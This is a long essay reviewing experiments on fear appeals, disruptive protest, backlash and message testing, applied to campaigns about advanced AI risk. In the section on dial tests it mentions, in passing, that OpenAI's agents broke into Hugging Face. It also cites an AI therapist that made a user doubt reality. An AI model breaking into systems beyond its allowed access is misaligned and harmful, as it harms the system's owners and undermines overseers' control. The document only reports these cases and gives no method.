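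Wellcome also cites smoking, which governments tightly restricted only decades after the basic facts were widely known. The restrictions came as campaigners shifted their emphasis from smokers' own health to the harm to people around them. "Passive smoking" was a useful name for that harm, but the shift also changed the substance of the debate. It weakened the argument that smoking was a private choice and gave waiters and office workers a reason to demand smoke-free workplaces. New medical evidence on secondhand smoke arrived in the same period, so the change in emphasis doesn't fully explain the restrictions.

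## Whether alarming messages and disruptive protest cause backlash

A badly chosen name mostly wastes a campaign's effort. Frightening people or blocking their way to work could do more damage by turning them against a cause they might otherwise have supported.

Alarming messages and disruptive protest could turn people against the message, the messenger or the policy. A nurse who reads that AI may kill everyone might find the claim absurd and worry less. If protesters stop her bus, she might dislike them but still worry about AI, or she might decide that any law they support must be bad. Researchers often measure only one of these reactions. A poll showing that most people dislike a protest group doesn't show that the group has reduced support for its policy.

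### The case against frightening people

*Apocalypse Soon?* (Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, 2011) proposed that many people need to see the world as fair and orderly. A forecast of catastrophe for innocent people threatens that belief, and some people protect it by doubting the forecast.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes two experiments. In the first, 97 Berkeley students read a news article that began with facts from the UN's climate panel. For half of them, the article ended with apocalyptic consequences, and for the other half it ended with possible solutions, such as technology to cut emissions. Readers of the apocalyptic version became more skeptical about global warming, especially if they believed strongly in a just world. In the second, 45 volunteers unscrambled sentences before watching a video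 of children in danger from global warming. Those whose sentences were about justice prevailing were more skeptical afterward and less willing to cut their own emissions.

These experiments were very small. Everyone in the second one watched the frightening video, so it can't show the video's effect on people in general. Ten years later, Feinberg and Willer themselves joined a plan to repeat the work with 6,860 people. Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021) explained in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* that the original studies had too few participants and that opinion on climate change had shifted since.

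O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole (2009), in *Fear Won't Do It*, made a milder case. In two studies of climate images, they found that frightening pictures attracted attention but were generally poor at engaging people personally. Unthreatening images that connected with people's everyday concerns did better. If they are right, alarming messages are often ineffective, but not necessarily harmful.

### What health campaigns found about fear

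For more than sixty years, health researchers have tested *fear appeals*, messages that describe the harm people will suffer if they don't take a recommended action. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is the largest *meta-analysis* (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) of this research, covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. On average, people who saw the more frightening message moved toward its recommendation by 0.29 standard deviations, relative to people who saw a milder message or none. The average person in the first group would therefore score higher than about 61% of the second group.

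The size of the effect depended on what else the message contained and what it asked for.

| Feature of the message | Effect with it | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Assures people that the remedy works or that they can carry it out | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Asks for a one-time action rather than a repeated one | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Stresses both that the harm is severe and that the reader is at risk | 0.39 | 0.12 |

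Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. Even messages that offered no assurance had a positive effect. But making a message more frightening helped only up to a point. In the 21 samples where researchers tested at least three levels of fear, the highest level did no better than a moderate one (a difference of −0.05, confidence interval −0.34 to 0.24).

A frightening message can also assure people that the remedy works or that they are capable of carrying it out. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, examined these assurances separately in 158 comparisons, counting only what people did or intended to do. Frightening messages had an effect of 0.35 when they said that the remedy works and 0.18 when they didn't mention this. Telling people that they were capable of the action made no difference.

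The topic mattered a great deal too. Fear appeals about cancer had an average effect of 0.55, while those about the environment had almost none (0.06). Tannenbaum and colleagues found a larger effect for environmental and social topics, 0.24, but they also counted changes in attitude. A likely reason for the difference is that a cancer message can recommend a scan that may save the reader's life, while nothing one person does will noticeably change the climate.

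Critics of fear appeals use a stricter test. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) included only experiments that measured behavior and varied the threat separately from the assurance that people could do something effective about it. Only six qualified, and in these a threat changed behavior only when people had that assurance. Most research does not measure behavior. A 2024 review of 54 articles, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, found only one that measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the frightening version of the message made no difference.

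A campaign on advanced AI can ask people to write to a legislator, but it will struggle to reassure them, because it can't honestly promise that the letter will make them safer. It can offer more reassurance if it has a bill, a vote date and a short list of undecided members, because readers can then see how a letter might matter.

### Gloom in 63 countries

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, ran a much larger test of alarming messages about climate change. They randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 messages or exercises, or to a control group that read a passage of literature. One of the 11 was a text of bleak facts meant to induce negative emotions. They then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and willingness to share a climate fact on social media. They also offered participants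 a tedious task, searching strings of numbers, and had a real tree planted for each page completed.

The gloomy text increased willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any of the other ten. It had no clear effect on average policy support, and people who read it seemed to plant fewer trees. Members of the team wrote in Scientific American that gloom "even backfired" on effortful behavior.

Part of the apparent backlash may have been tiredness, because the exercises that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest. When the researchers adjusted for the time each exercise took, some negative effects remained, but five of the other exercises now appeared to increase planting.

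More worryingly, the gloomy text reduced support for climate policies among people who started with low to moderate belief in climate change (below about 65 on a scale of 0 to 100). Average belief was 85.7, so few participants were in that range and the loss hardly affected the overall result. A campaign about a danger that more people doubt would have a larger share of its audience in that range.

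Other recent trials also found that alarm did more for easy acts than for demanding ones. In an earlier experiment by Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues, a threatening climate message made young adults more willing to engage in activism. Their replication, *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, found no such effect. In a field experiment with Extinction Rebellion's British branch, researchers showed Facebook advertisements for local climate talks to more than 350,000 people. According to LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026), urgent commands got more engagement than polite invitations, and pictures of floods and other climate impacts did better than pictures of protests. Focus groups had preferred the polite version, which is a good reason not to choose messages by focus group. But clicking on an advertisement takes much less effort than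 attending a talk.

*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how 17 exercises affected political action in a trial with 31,324 Americans. The most reliable exercise told people that acting together works and feels good, and it increased some kinds of advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. The student newspaper, The Stanford Daily, reported the result under the headline *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026). However, the exercise combined a cheerful tone with the assurance that collective action works, and the assurance may have mattered more.

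These findings conflict less than they seem to. In health experiments, alarming messages usually include a remedy that protects the reader, and they work moderately well. Climate messages seldom include such a remedy, so alarm leads people to share and click but to do little that takes effort. Feinberg and Willer compared gloomy messages with ones that offered solutions, while the health researchers compared more frightening messages with less frightening ones, so both could be right about which message worked better. The evidence that alarm makes people in general care less is weak, but there is better evidence that it can put off people who already doubt the danger. I would watch for this in a campaign on AI.

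### Corrections that were supposed to backfire

Campaigners also worry that arguing with doubters will entrench them. Much of this worry comes from Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler's *When Corrections Fail* (2010). They gave students a mock news story in which President Bush suggested that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction. Some versions added a correction citing an official American report that found no stockpiles. Conservatives who read the correction became more likely to believe in the weapons. The result became famous as the *backfire effect*, but the experiment had only 130 participants, and a follow-up the next year didn't find the effect among conservatives as a whole.

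Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for a backfire effect on a much larger scale. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019) reports five experiments with more than 10,100 people, testing corrections on 52 issues that already divided Americans. None of the corrections reliably backfired. On average, people of all political views moved toward the facts.

Nyhan and Reifler accepted much of this and ran further experiments with Wood and Porter, correcting claims Donald Trump had made during the 2016 campaign. His supporters came to hold more accurate beliefs but liked him as much as before. A campaign can therefore correct a false claim about AI with little fear of strengthening belief in it, but it shouldn't expect the correction to change anyone's vote.

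### When a cause acquires a party

People may accept a fact and still reject a policy they associate with their opponents. P. Sol Hart and Erik Nisbet (2012) showed 240 adults news stories about the health risks of climate change, varying who the likely victims were. Democrats and Republicans moved further apart on climate policy. Some of the stories reduced Republicans' support below that of Republicans who had read none, which Hart and Nisbet called a boomerang effect. However, dividing the 240 participants by party and story left only a few dozen people in each comparison.

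The boomerang effect has not held up well in larger samples. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten messaging strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and the effects differed little between the parties. None increased donations to environmental causes. Feinberg, Willer, Hart and Nisbet, who had earlier warned about backlash, helped to run the test.

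Surveys that test a single message may miss partisan backlash, though. In *Party Cues in the News*, Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula (2021) compared decades of American news coverage of climate change with polls. Democratic politicians appeared in the coverage more often than Republican ones, and Republican voters became more skeptical after Democrats became more prominent in it. Merkley and Stecula concluded that many Republicans had formed their views by noticing which side cared about the issue. The timing could have other explanations, such as conservative commentators responding to the same Democratic proposals.

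Experiments support the idea that a politician's endorsement can turn the other party's supporters against a policy. During the 2008 presidential election, Stephen Nicholson told some respondents that Barack Obama or John McCain supported a particular bill. Support from their own candidate did little to persuade respondents, but support from the opposing candidate turned them against the bill. If AI follows this pattern, a famous Democrat's endorsement could cost the cause more Republican support than any placard about extinction. The campaign would have contributed indirectly to that loss by seeking the endorsement.

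### When opponents answer

Most framing experiments show people arguments from only one side. Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007) also tested what happens when people see both. For example, they asked people about a proposal to limit urban growth after showing them an argument that it would protect open space, an argument that it would raise housing prices, or both. A strong argument on its own moved opinion considerably. When people read equally strong arguments from each side, they ended up near the views they would have held anyway. A weak argument could hurt its own side when a strong one opposed it, apparently because the contrast made the stronger side look better.

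In a second project, published in 2010, Chong and Druckman separated the opposing arguments by days or weeks. Many people sided with the argument they had heard last. Those who had formed a firm opinion on hearing the first argument were more resistant to the second.

If an experiment finds a 4-point gain from an uncontested message, that is close to the most the message would gain in a real campaign, where opponents reply. An AI company facing a costly law will say that the danger is speculative, that the law would eliminate jobs, or that China would benefit. Campaigners can learn more by testing their message alongside those replies. Timing also matters, because an awareness day in March does little to influence a vote in June if the industry advertises in May.

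### The activist's dilemma

Protesters who block a road get noticed, but they also annoy the people they want to persuade. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) called this *the activist's dilemma*. In six experiments, respondents read about protests by various movements, including ones for animal rights, against abortion and against Donald Trump. Some read about moderate protests and others about extreme ones that involved, for example, blocking highways or vandalizing property.

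In all six experiments, extreme tactics reduced support for the movement, and in five they also reduced support for its cause. People found the extreme actions immoral, felt less connected to the protesters and were less inclined to identify with them. These effects appeared largely regardless of people's earlier views on the issue.

Outside a survey, though, a polite rally may get no coverage. A group choosing between a blockade and a march has to weigh the goodwill a blockade would lose against the larger number of people who would hear about it.

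Disruptive protest also damages the protesters' reputation more consistently than it damages their cause. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments by Jarren Nylund and colleagues, one with 178 Australian students and one with 511 British adults. Respondents read about climate activists who either held placards at a peaceful rally or blockaded a building and spray-painted it. In both experiments, people thought worse of the disruptive group. In the British one, which asked more detailed questions, reading about the disruptive protest also made people more concerned about climate change and more willing to act on it. It made no difference whether the target was a fossil fuel company or a shopping center.

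Nylund suggested that climate change is so familiar that people can separate their views of it from their views of the activists. That would be less true of a newer issue such as AI risk, because someone who first hears of it when protesters block a bridge has little else to base an opinion on.

There is some evidence that violent protest, as distinct from disruption, causes a backlash among voters. Omar Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Counties near nonviolent protests moved toward the Democrats by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points in presidential elections. Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, after the murder of Martin Luther King, to estimate that violent protests moved white voters toward the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points. The method has the same weaknesses as the rain studies of the Tea Party and Earth Day, but this is some of the only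 evidence that a backlash changed how people voted.

### How radicals can help moderates

An unpopular group may still help its allies, an outcome sociologists call a *radical flank effect*. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested it in two experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Participants rated a moderate group after reading about another group in the same movement. When the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, people supported the moderates more because they seemed less extreme by comparison.

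Radical demands alone didn't have this effect. An AI group that calls for a permanent ban but holds only lawful rallies may therefore do little to make a group that wants safety tests look reasonable.

Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) found something similar during a real campaign. In November 2022, members of Just Stop Oil, which wanted Britain to stop licensing new oil and gas projects, stopped traffic on several days by climbing gantries over the M25, the motorway around London. The researchers surveyed about 1,400 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, an older, more conventional group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

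The survey had no comparison group that the protest could not have reached, and people who follow the news closely may notice both the radical and the moderate groups. It also found increased sympathy for an organization, not increased support for a law. Still, the survey and the experiments found effects in the same direction, and neither found that the radicals' behavior reduced support for the moderates.

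### Extinction Rebellion in London

In April 2019, Extinction Rebellion blocked five road junctions in central London for about ten days, and police made more than 1,000 arrests. Kenward and Brick (2024), in *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom*, studied the effect on public opinion with a panel survey and an experiment. Extinction Rebellion commissioned the data and Kenward was a member, but Brick was independent and they registered most of their analysis in advance.

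The survey questioned 832 people before the protest, 540 during it and 442 afterward. The share who had heard of Extinction Rebellion rose from 9% to 48% within days. Concern about the environment rose by 0.06 standard deviations during the protest and was 0.16 above its starting level a few weeks later. Average support for the disruption didn't change significantly, but opinions of it became more polarized.

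Kenward and Brick think the protest probably caused some of the increase in concern, but there are two reasons to doubt this. In their data, concern rose no more among people who had just learned of Extinction Rebellion than among people who still hadn't heard of it. The BBC also broadcast a prominent David Attenborough documentary on climate change on April 18, the day the survey's second round began.

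The experiment included 1,441 people recruited within 31 hours of the start, before most had seen any coverage. Each person saw a BBC report, a *Daily Mail* article, Extinction Rebellion's own video or an unrelated clip about Shakespeare.

| Outcome | BBC report | *Daily Mail* article | Extinction Rebellion video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental concern | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Dissatisfaction with the government's action | No effect | No effect | Small rise |
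| Support for the disruption | Small rise | No effect | Medium to large rise |
| Intention to take part in activism | No effect | Very small fall | Very small rise |
| Support for a citizens' assembly | No effect | Small fall | No effect |

The same protest therefore had different effects depending on who reported it, even though Kenward and Brick considered the *Mail* article fairly neutral. Protesters control their own video, but most of the public will see somebody else's account of the protest.

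Parliament declared a climate emergency on May 1, within a week of the protest's end, but the declaration had no legal force. In June the government legally committed to net zero emissions by 2050, whereas Extinction Rebellion wanted the target met by 2025. Ministers had asked their climate advisers about a net zero target in October 2018, before the group's first large protests. House of Commons committees also set up a citizens' assembly on climate change, another of the group's demands, but only to give advice. The protest may have hurried some of these decisions, but Kenward and Brick conclude that it did not lead to better environmental policy. They also cite American research that links environmental protest to new national laws, most clearly when the public already favored them.

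### British protest since 2023

Later protests were smaller and less popular, and more people had already made up their minds about them. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports preliminary results from a trial that used real news coverage. The researchers collected every mainstream British article on disruptive environmental protest over two years and randomly selected 100, with widely read articles more likely to be chosen. They compared 2,573 people who had each read one article with 649 who had read none.

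The share of readers who named the environment as one of the country's top problems rose by 13% from a starting level of 13%. Support for three climate policies rose by 3% from 47%, while the share of people who saw themselves as environmentalists fell by 5% from 54%. Concern about climate change and intentions to act did not measurably change. The changes are probably in percentage points, because with groups of this size a rise from 13% to less than 15% could easily be due to chance. If so, one article doubled, at least for the next few minutes, the share of people who named the environment as a top problem.

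The gain in policy support is less certain, since a 3-point difference between groups of this size would normally be within the margin of error unless the researchers used a finer measure. Vandeweerdt leans toward thinking the protests did more good than harm, because policy support matters more than whether people call themselves environmentalists. When the team asked twelve colleagues, six agreed, one disagreed and five were unsure. Over the same period, British attitudes to the environment became somewhat less favorable overall, so any help from the protests did not reverse the trend.

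The clearest policy backlash in Britain was against the protesters. The Public Order Act of 2023 created new offenses for tactics that climate groups had used, such as locking oneself to objects and interfering with major roads. In 2024, a court sentenced five people who had planned the M25 protest to four or five years in prison, though judges later shortened the sentences. The Labour Party won that year's election promising to issue no licenses for new oil and gas fields, close to what Just Stop Oil had demanded. More conventional groups had asked for the same thing, so the promise is weak evidence that blocking roads worked. But punishing a group's methods evidently does not always stop a government from adopting much of what the group wants.

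### Predictions for a contested future risk

The predictions below apply these results to a campaign about a danger that has mostly not happened yet and that many people doubt, such as losing control of AI. The thresholds are judgment calls, but each prediction could turn out to be wrong.

1. Compared with a neutral text, an alarming message will increase sharing by more percentage points than it increases letters sent to legislators. An equal or larger increase in letters would refute this.
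2. Adding a specific bill, and a believable account of how a letter could help it pass, will get more people to write than the same alarm alone. The prediction fails if a trial large enough to detect a 2-point difference finds none.
3. Alarm will not reduce average support for regulation, but it may do so among people who start out doubtful. Two large trials that each found an average fall of at least 2 points would refute the first half. If doubters moved the same way as everyone else, the second half would be wrong.
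4. A message will lose at least half of its effect on policy support when people also read a strong reply from the industry. It fails if most of the effect survives.
5. A disruptive but nonviolent protest will make the issue more salient and the group less popular, while support for the policy moves by less than 5 points in either direction. A larger fall in policy support, compared with people who saw no coverage, would mean that the backlash had spread from the messenger to the policy.
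6. If the leaders of one major party adopt the cause and those of the other reject it, the gap between their voters on AI regulation will widen by more than 10 points within two years. A smaller change would suggest that AI is harder to turn into a partisan issue than climate change was.

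## Experiments on messages about advanced AI risk

Some campaigners who fear that advanced AI could kill everyone think people should hear about this main danger first. Others expect most people to ignore it, and would open with jobs, children or the environment. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that, for about a decade, donors worried about extinction spent their money mostly on persuading elite institutions. Few people therefore had a reason to test messages on the public. Most of the tests below are from 2025 and 2026, and campaigners or their allies ran several of them.

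### An American test that ranked extinction last

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk, which includes extinction. Jobs scored highest, and children also did well. Existential risk scored lowest. It came last or second to last in most demographic groups, and its best result was fourth place, among people aged 18 to 24.

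Two of the four researchers worked for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now focus on AI safety. The others worked for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank.

They used *maximum difference scaling* (MaxDiff), also known as best-worst scoring. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question displayed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. A simple way to score a message is:

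score = (times picked as best − times picked as worst) / times shown

A message scores 1 if people pick it as the best every time they see it, and −1 if they always pick it as the worst. Researchers often fit a statistical model to the same choices instead of calculating this score.

The scores don't measure how many people would act after reading a message. In this invented example, 5% of people would write to a legislator without reading any message. The last two columns give two possibilities for how many would write after reading each message.

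| Message | Best-worst score | Share who write, case A | Share who write, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 1 | 12% | 4% |
| Children | 0 | 11% | 3% |
| Weapons | 0 | 10% | 2% |
| Extinction | −1 | 9% | 1% |

In case A, the extinction message nearly doubles the number of letters, while in case B even the winning message reduces it. Respondents could make the same MaxDiff choices in both cases, because every respondent reads the messages and nobody has to write a letter.

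The scores also balance out around zero, because people pick one best and one worst message in every question. Some theme therefore has to come last, even if all of them are persuasive. The mental health theme scored poorly mainly because of one message, about an AI therapist that made the user doubt what was real. Without it, the theme averaged zero, which means only that people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst.

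A message can also score poorly on average but motivate a small minority to act. If 2% of readers found the extinction message so alarming that they volunteered, while the other 98% picked it as the worst, it would finish last but might still recruit more volunteers than a message that everybody mildly liked. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that warnings of mortal danger moved people in the AI safety community to act, but think such people are unusual. Their rarity matters less to a group looking for its first thousand members than to one that needs to swing an election.

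MaxDiff has an advantage over ordinary polls because it forces people to choose, whereas in a poll they can say that everything worries them. Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025 and found that 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships, yet respondents ranked AI itself below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Forcing people to choose gives a better idea of which message to put at the top of a leaflet, but it doesn't show whether the leaflet would get anyone to act.

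Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological reasons for the weak result: reminders of death make people defensive, people underestimate exponential growth, and they engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that the first or third reason explains reactions to AI messages. Their results fit the third better than the first. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about extinction, although both concern death on a huge scale, and weapons are easier to picture.

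### A British trial with a real petition

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, reported a trial with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about different AI harms, and the Lab then measured their willingness to act and gave them a real petition for AI regulation. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives some of the scores from the Lab's index, which sets the most mobilizing harm at 100. The table shows them beside the American results.

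| Theme | American test | British index |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental harm | Not tested | 100 |
| Jobs | Highest | 58 |
| Relationships | Not a separate theme | 38 |
| Children | Also high | Not a separate theme |
| Extinction | Lowest | 14 |

Extinction came last in both tests, but the results otherwise had little in common. Jobs came first in the American test, but in the British test they scored only a little over half as high as the environment. Environmental harm wasn't among the six themes in the American test, so we can't tell how it would have scored there.

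More than a quarter of the British participants signed the petition. But the index doesn't show what share signed after reading about each harm, so scores of 100 and 14 could reflect a large gap in signatures or a fairly small one. The Lab originally planned to have eight groups. If it kept that design, each group had about 430 people, and the signing rates for two harms would need to differ by about 6 percentage points to rule out chance.

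Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. This is plausible because a data center, unlike extinction, has an owner to blame and a planning committee that can refuse it. The Lab also expected this result. In Waging Nonviolence (2025), its director had called anger the most obvious ingredient of a movement, though registering the trial in advance would have limited how much that expectation could influence the analysis. The larger problem is that the Lab randomly assigned which harms people read about, not how angry they became. People who were already inclined to sign may also anger easily, in which case a more infuriating text would not produce more signatures.

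People were most worried about one harm but most willing to act on another. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reported from the Lab's research that AI-enabled warfare worried people most, and inferred that it was the harm most likely to make them protest. However, environmental harm ranked highest on the index of willingness to act. A campaign that chose its message by polling people about their worries might therefore have chosen the wrong one.

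It is not entirely clear who paid for the trial. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk* (Nadel, 2025), the Lab asked for $52,750 on Manifund to test messages on about 1,600 people and do other research. The request had raised nothing with 15 days left that December. The completed trial was about twice as large as the one proposed, so the money presumably came from elsewhere. Over the previous year, the Climate Emergency Fund, the Joseph Rowntree Foundation and the craigslist Charitable Fund were among the donors supporting the Lab's work on climate, animal rights and AI.

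The forum essay argues that real-world turnout confirms the ranking, because a march about extinction drew 300 people while hundreds of thousands were organizing against local data centers. The comparison is unfair because people who live near a proposed data center have electricity bills and house prices at stake, and they can win by persuading a local council. The marchers in London would have lacked those advantages even if their placards had been about water use.

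### Whether extinction messages persuade anyone

In a 2025 paper, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich reported three experiments comparing extinction messages with other messages about AI. The experiments involved 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its benefits or about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but did not make them less concerned about present harms.

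Critics of the extinction frame often say it distracts people from harms AI is already causing. If people had a fixed amount of worry about AI, this result should have shown that more worry about extinction left less for discrimination, but it didn't. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts this as evidence against distraction in individuals, but points out that institutions may behave differently. A parliamentary committee has a fixed number of hearings and a funding agency has a fixed budget. If extinction risk uses these up, present harms get less attention and money even when every voter still cares about them, and a survey experiment can't test for this.

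*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people who heard much more argument than a headline contains. They attended an hour-long event at Harvard on March 11, 2026, at which Kestin and Soares were themselves the moderator and the speaker. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a physics teacher at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions.

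The 89 people who completed both surveys estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment if nobody restrained the companies. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% afterward. The table groups them by how much they said they had heard about the subject beforehand, and omits the one person who had heard nothing.

| Previous familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
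|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers seem to have found the case persuasive when they heard it at length. But they had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and there was no comparison group. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and if they were the least impressed, the average shift is too high. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only at the end, when people who had just changed their minds might well decide they had known little beforehand. The fall among experts comes from two people.

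The survey measured beliefs, so it doesn't show whether anyone who left more worried went on to write a letter. An organizer could find out by collecting signatures at the door and checking a month later how many signers had done anything else.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Kestin and Soares also asked about a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal ...". Agreement at the event rose from 93% to 96%. Agreement was lower, at 70%, in a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute.

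Most Americans accepted the extinction frame when a pollster presented it to them, and two years later other respondents ranked it last. These results are compatible, because someone can agree that extinction deserves attention and still find a message about their job more compelling.

Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in the effective altruism movement, found in its own 2023 survey that 59% of Americans agreed with the sentence and 26% disagreed. The most common reason opponents gave, cited by 36% of them, was that other problems mattered more, and many named climate change. About 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and some others thought it might become a threat later but wasn't one yet.

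The comparison with nuclear war and pandemics may have caused part of this trouble. It was meant to convey seriousness, but it also invites people to compare AI with dangers they already know, and they rank AI lower. Someone who would have accepted "AI could be extremely dangerous" may object to "as dangerous as nuclear war". However, the reasons people give for an opinion are often not what led them to it. A trial that randomly removed the comparison for half the respondents would be a better guide to its effect.

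Many arguments about AI are also hard to picture. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, a report on another message study, cites a thought experiment in which an AI is asked to copy a strawberry cell by cell, which is meant to show how a harmless request could end badly. Most readers would see no danger in it. The report suggests saying instead that AI systems able to do human work could earn money, rent more computers and multiply into the billions. Both arguments concern the same loss of control, so a campaign could switch examples without changing its frame.

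### Starting with present harms

Campaigners could also discuss present harms first to introduce future ones. Engagious, a research firm, tested this approach in July and August 2026 in *dial tests*, where people turn a dial as they listen to a script to show how they feel about each part. It tested conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in separate groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) doesn't name a client or give the number of participants.

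The script began with jobs, data centers, harm to children and privacy, then moved to catastrophic risks, and ended with specific rules, such as government tests of AI systems, reports of dangerous incidents and a "kill switch". In the first round, the part about catastrophe cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

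Before the second round, details emerged of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of that incident, and reports that it had a sizable persuasive effect. Talk of catastrophic risks no longer seemed like fearmongering to participants. Most of them hadn't heard of the break-in, three or four weeks after it became one of the biggest AI stories of the year. Evidently a focusing event doesn't reach everyone, so campaigners can still inform people about it.

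These are focus groups, which are better for generating ideas than for measuring effects. Between rounds, Engagious also dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber, added one that AI is dehumanizing, and acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped. The firm doesn't report playing the script with catastrophe first, so the effect of the order remains untested.

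In an experiment, Brodeur, an economist at the University of Ottawa, and colleagues gave people favorable or unfavorable messages about AI's effect on the environment, delivered by either a scientist or a journalist. Unfavorable messages increased support for regulation and reduced support for government subsidies, and the messenger made little difference. The conservatives Engagious studied may have objected to the particular executives, or to being warned about a product by the people selling it.

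The argument for starting with present harms depends mostly on whether the resulting rules also help with advanced AI risks. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger over harms such as the suicides of teenagers who had talked to chatbots will produce rules with wider uses, including safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. The people who run those tests and audits could later look for more dangerous abilities. Trippenbach and colleagues also warn that lawmakers could instead stop at age limits and parental controls. If Wlezien's thermostat model applies to regulation, a chatbot law of that kind might even reduce public demand for a stronger one.

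Early polling suggests that growing opposition to data centers may not increase demand for AI regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who opposed new data centers in their area rose from 49% to 61% in four months, while demand for AI regulation held steady. Opponents may simply want the data centers built somewhere else.

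Another, less discouraging explanation is that demand for regulation was already high, which left little room for it to grow. *UK Compass*, a survey of 2,774 British adults that also tested five policy messages, found that the public overwhelmingly favored more active regulation. Nuclear freeze campaigners had the same difficulty with *The Day After*, because most Americans already agreed with them. In both cases, a campaign has more to gain from getting supporters to act than from winning new ones.

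The choice of frame also depends on the campaign's goal. Participants in the first Engagious round supported the proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a group that wants safety tests may not need to persuade anyone that AI could cause extinction. But a message about jobs is a weak argument for the halt that PauseAI wants, and a minister could respond by offering retraining.

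### Backlash or only weaker mobilization

None of these studies found that people who read about extinction ended up less concerned, or less supportive of regulation, than similar people who hadn't. In the study with the most suitable design, by Hoes and Gilardi, concern about catastrophe rose. The American and British rankings suggest that extinction mobilizes fewer people than other themes do. That matters to a campaign with a limited budget, but a theme that ranks last can still have a positive effect.

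The closest thing to backlash came from the conservatives in the first Engagious round, who were unconvinced by warnings of catastrophe but still supported the rules.

Some people may also refuse to join a movement that is solely about extinction. A commenter on *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* would refuse, but would join one about harms that are visible now. The commenter thinks the arguments for extinction risk are wrong and help AI companies with their marketing. This is one anecdote, but few of these tests would detect such a loss because respondents seldom have the chance to join anything. Conversely, many of PauseAI's volunteers joined because they fear extinction, and some might leave a group that stopped talking about it.

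It is too early to rule out backlash. The climate experiment in 63 countries found that gloomy messages reduced policy support only among people who started out doubtful, and the published averages for AI could hide a similar fall. AI has also had less time than climate change to become a party issue. Economists surveyed 11,418 people in Germany, Italy and the United States about automation policies in late 2024, and later reported that parties had not taken strong positions on recent technological change. A message that did no harm in these tests could become divisive once one party adopts it.

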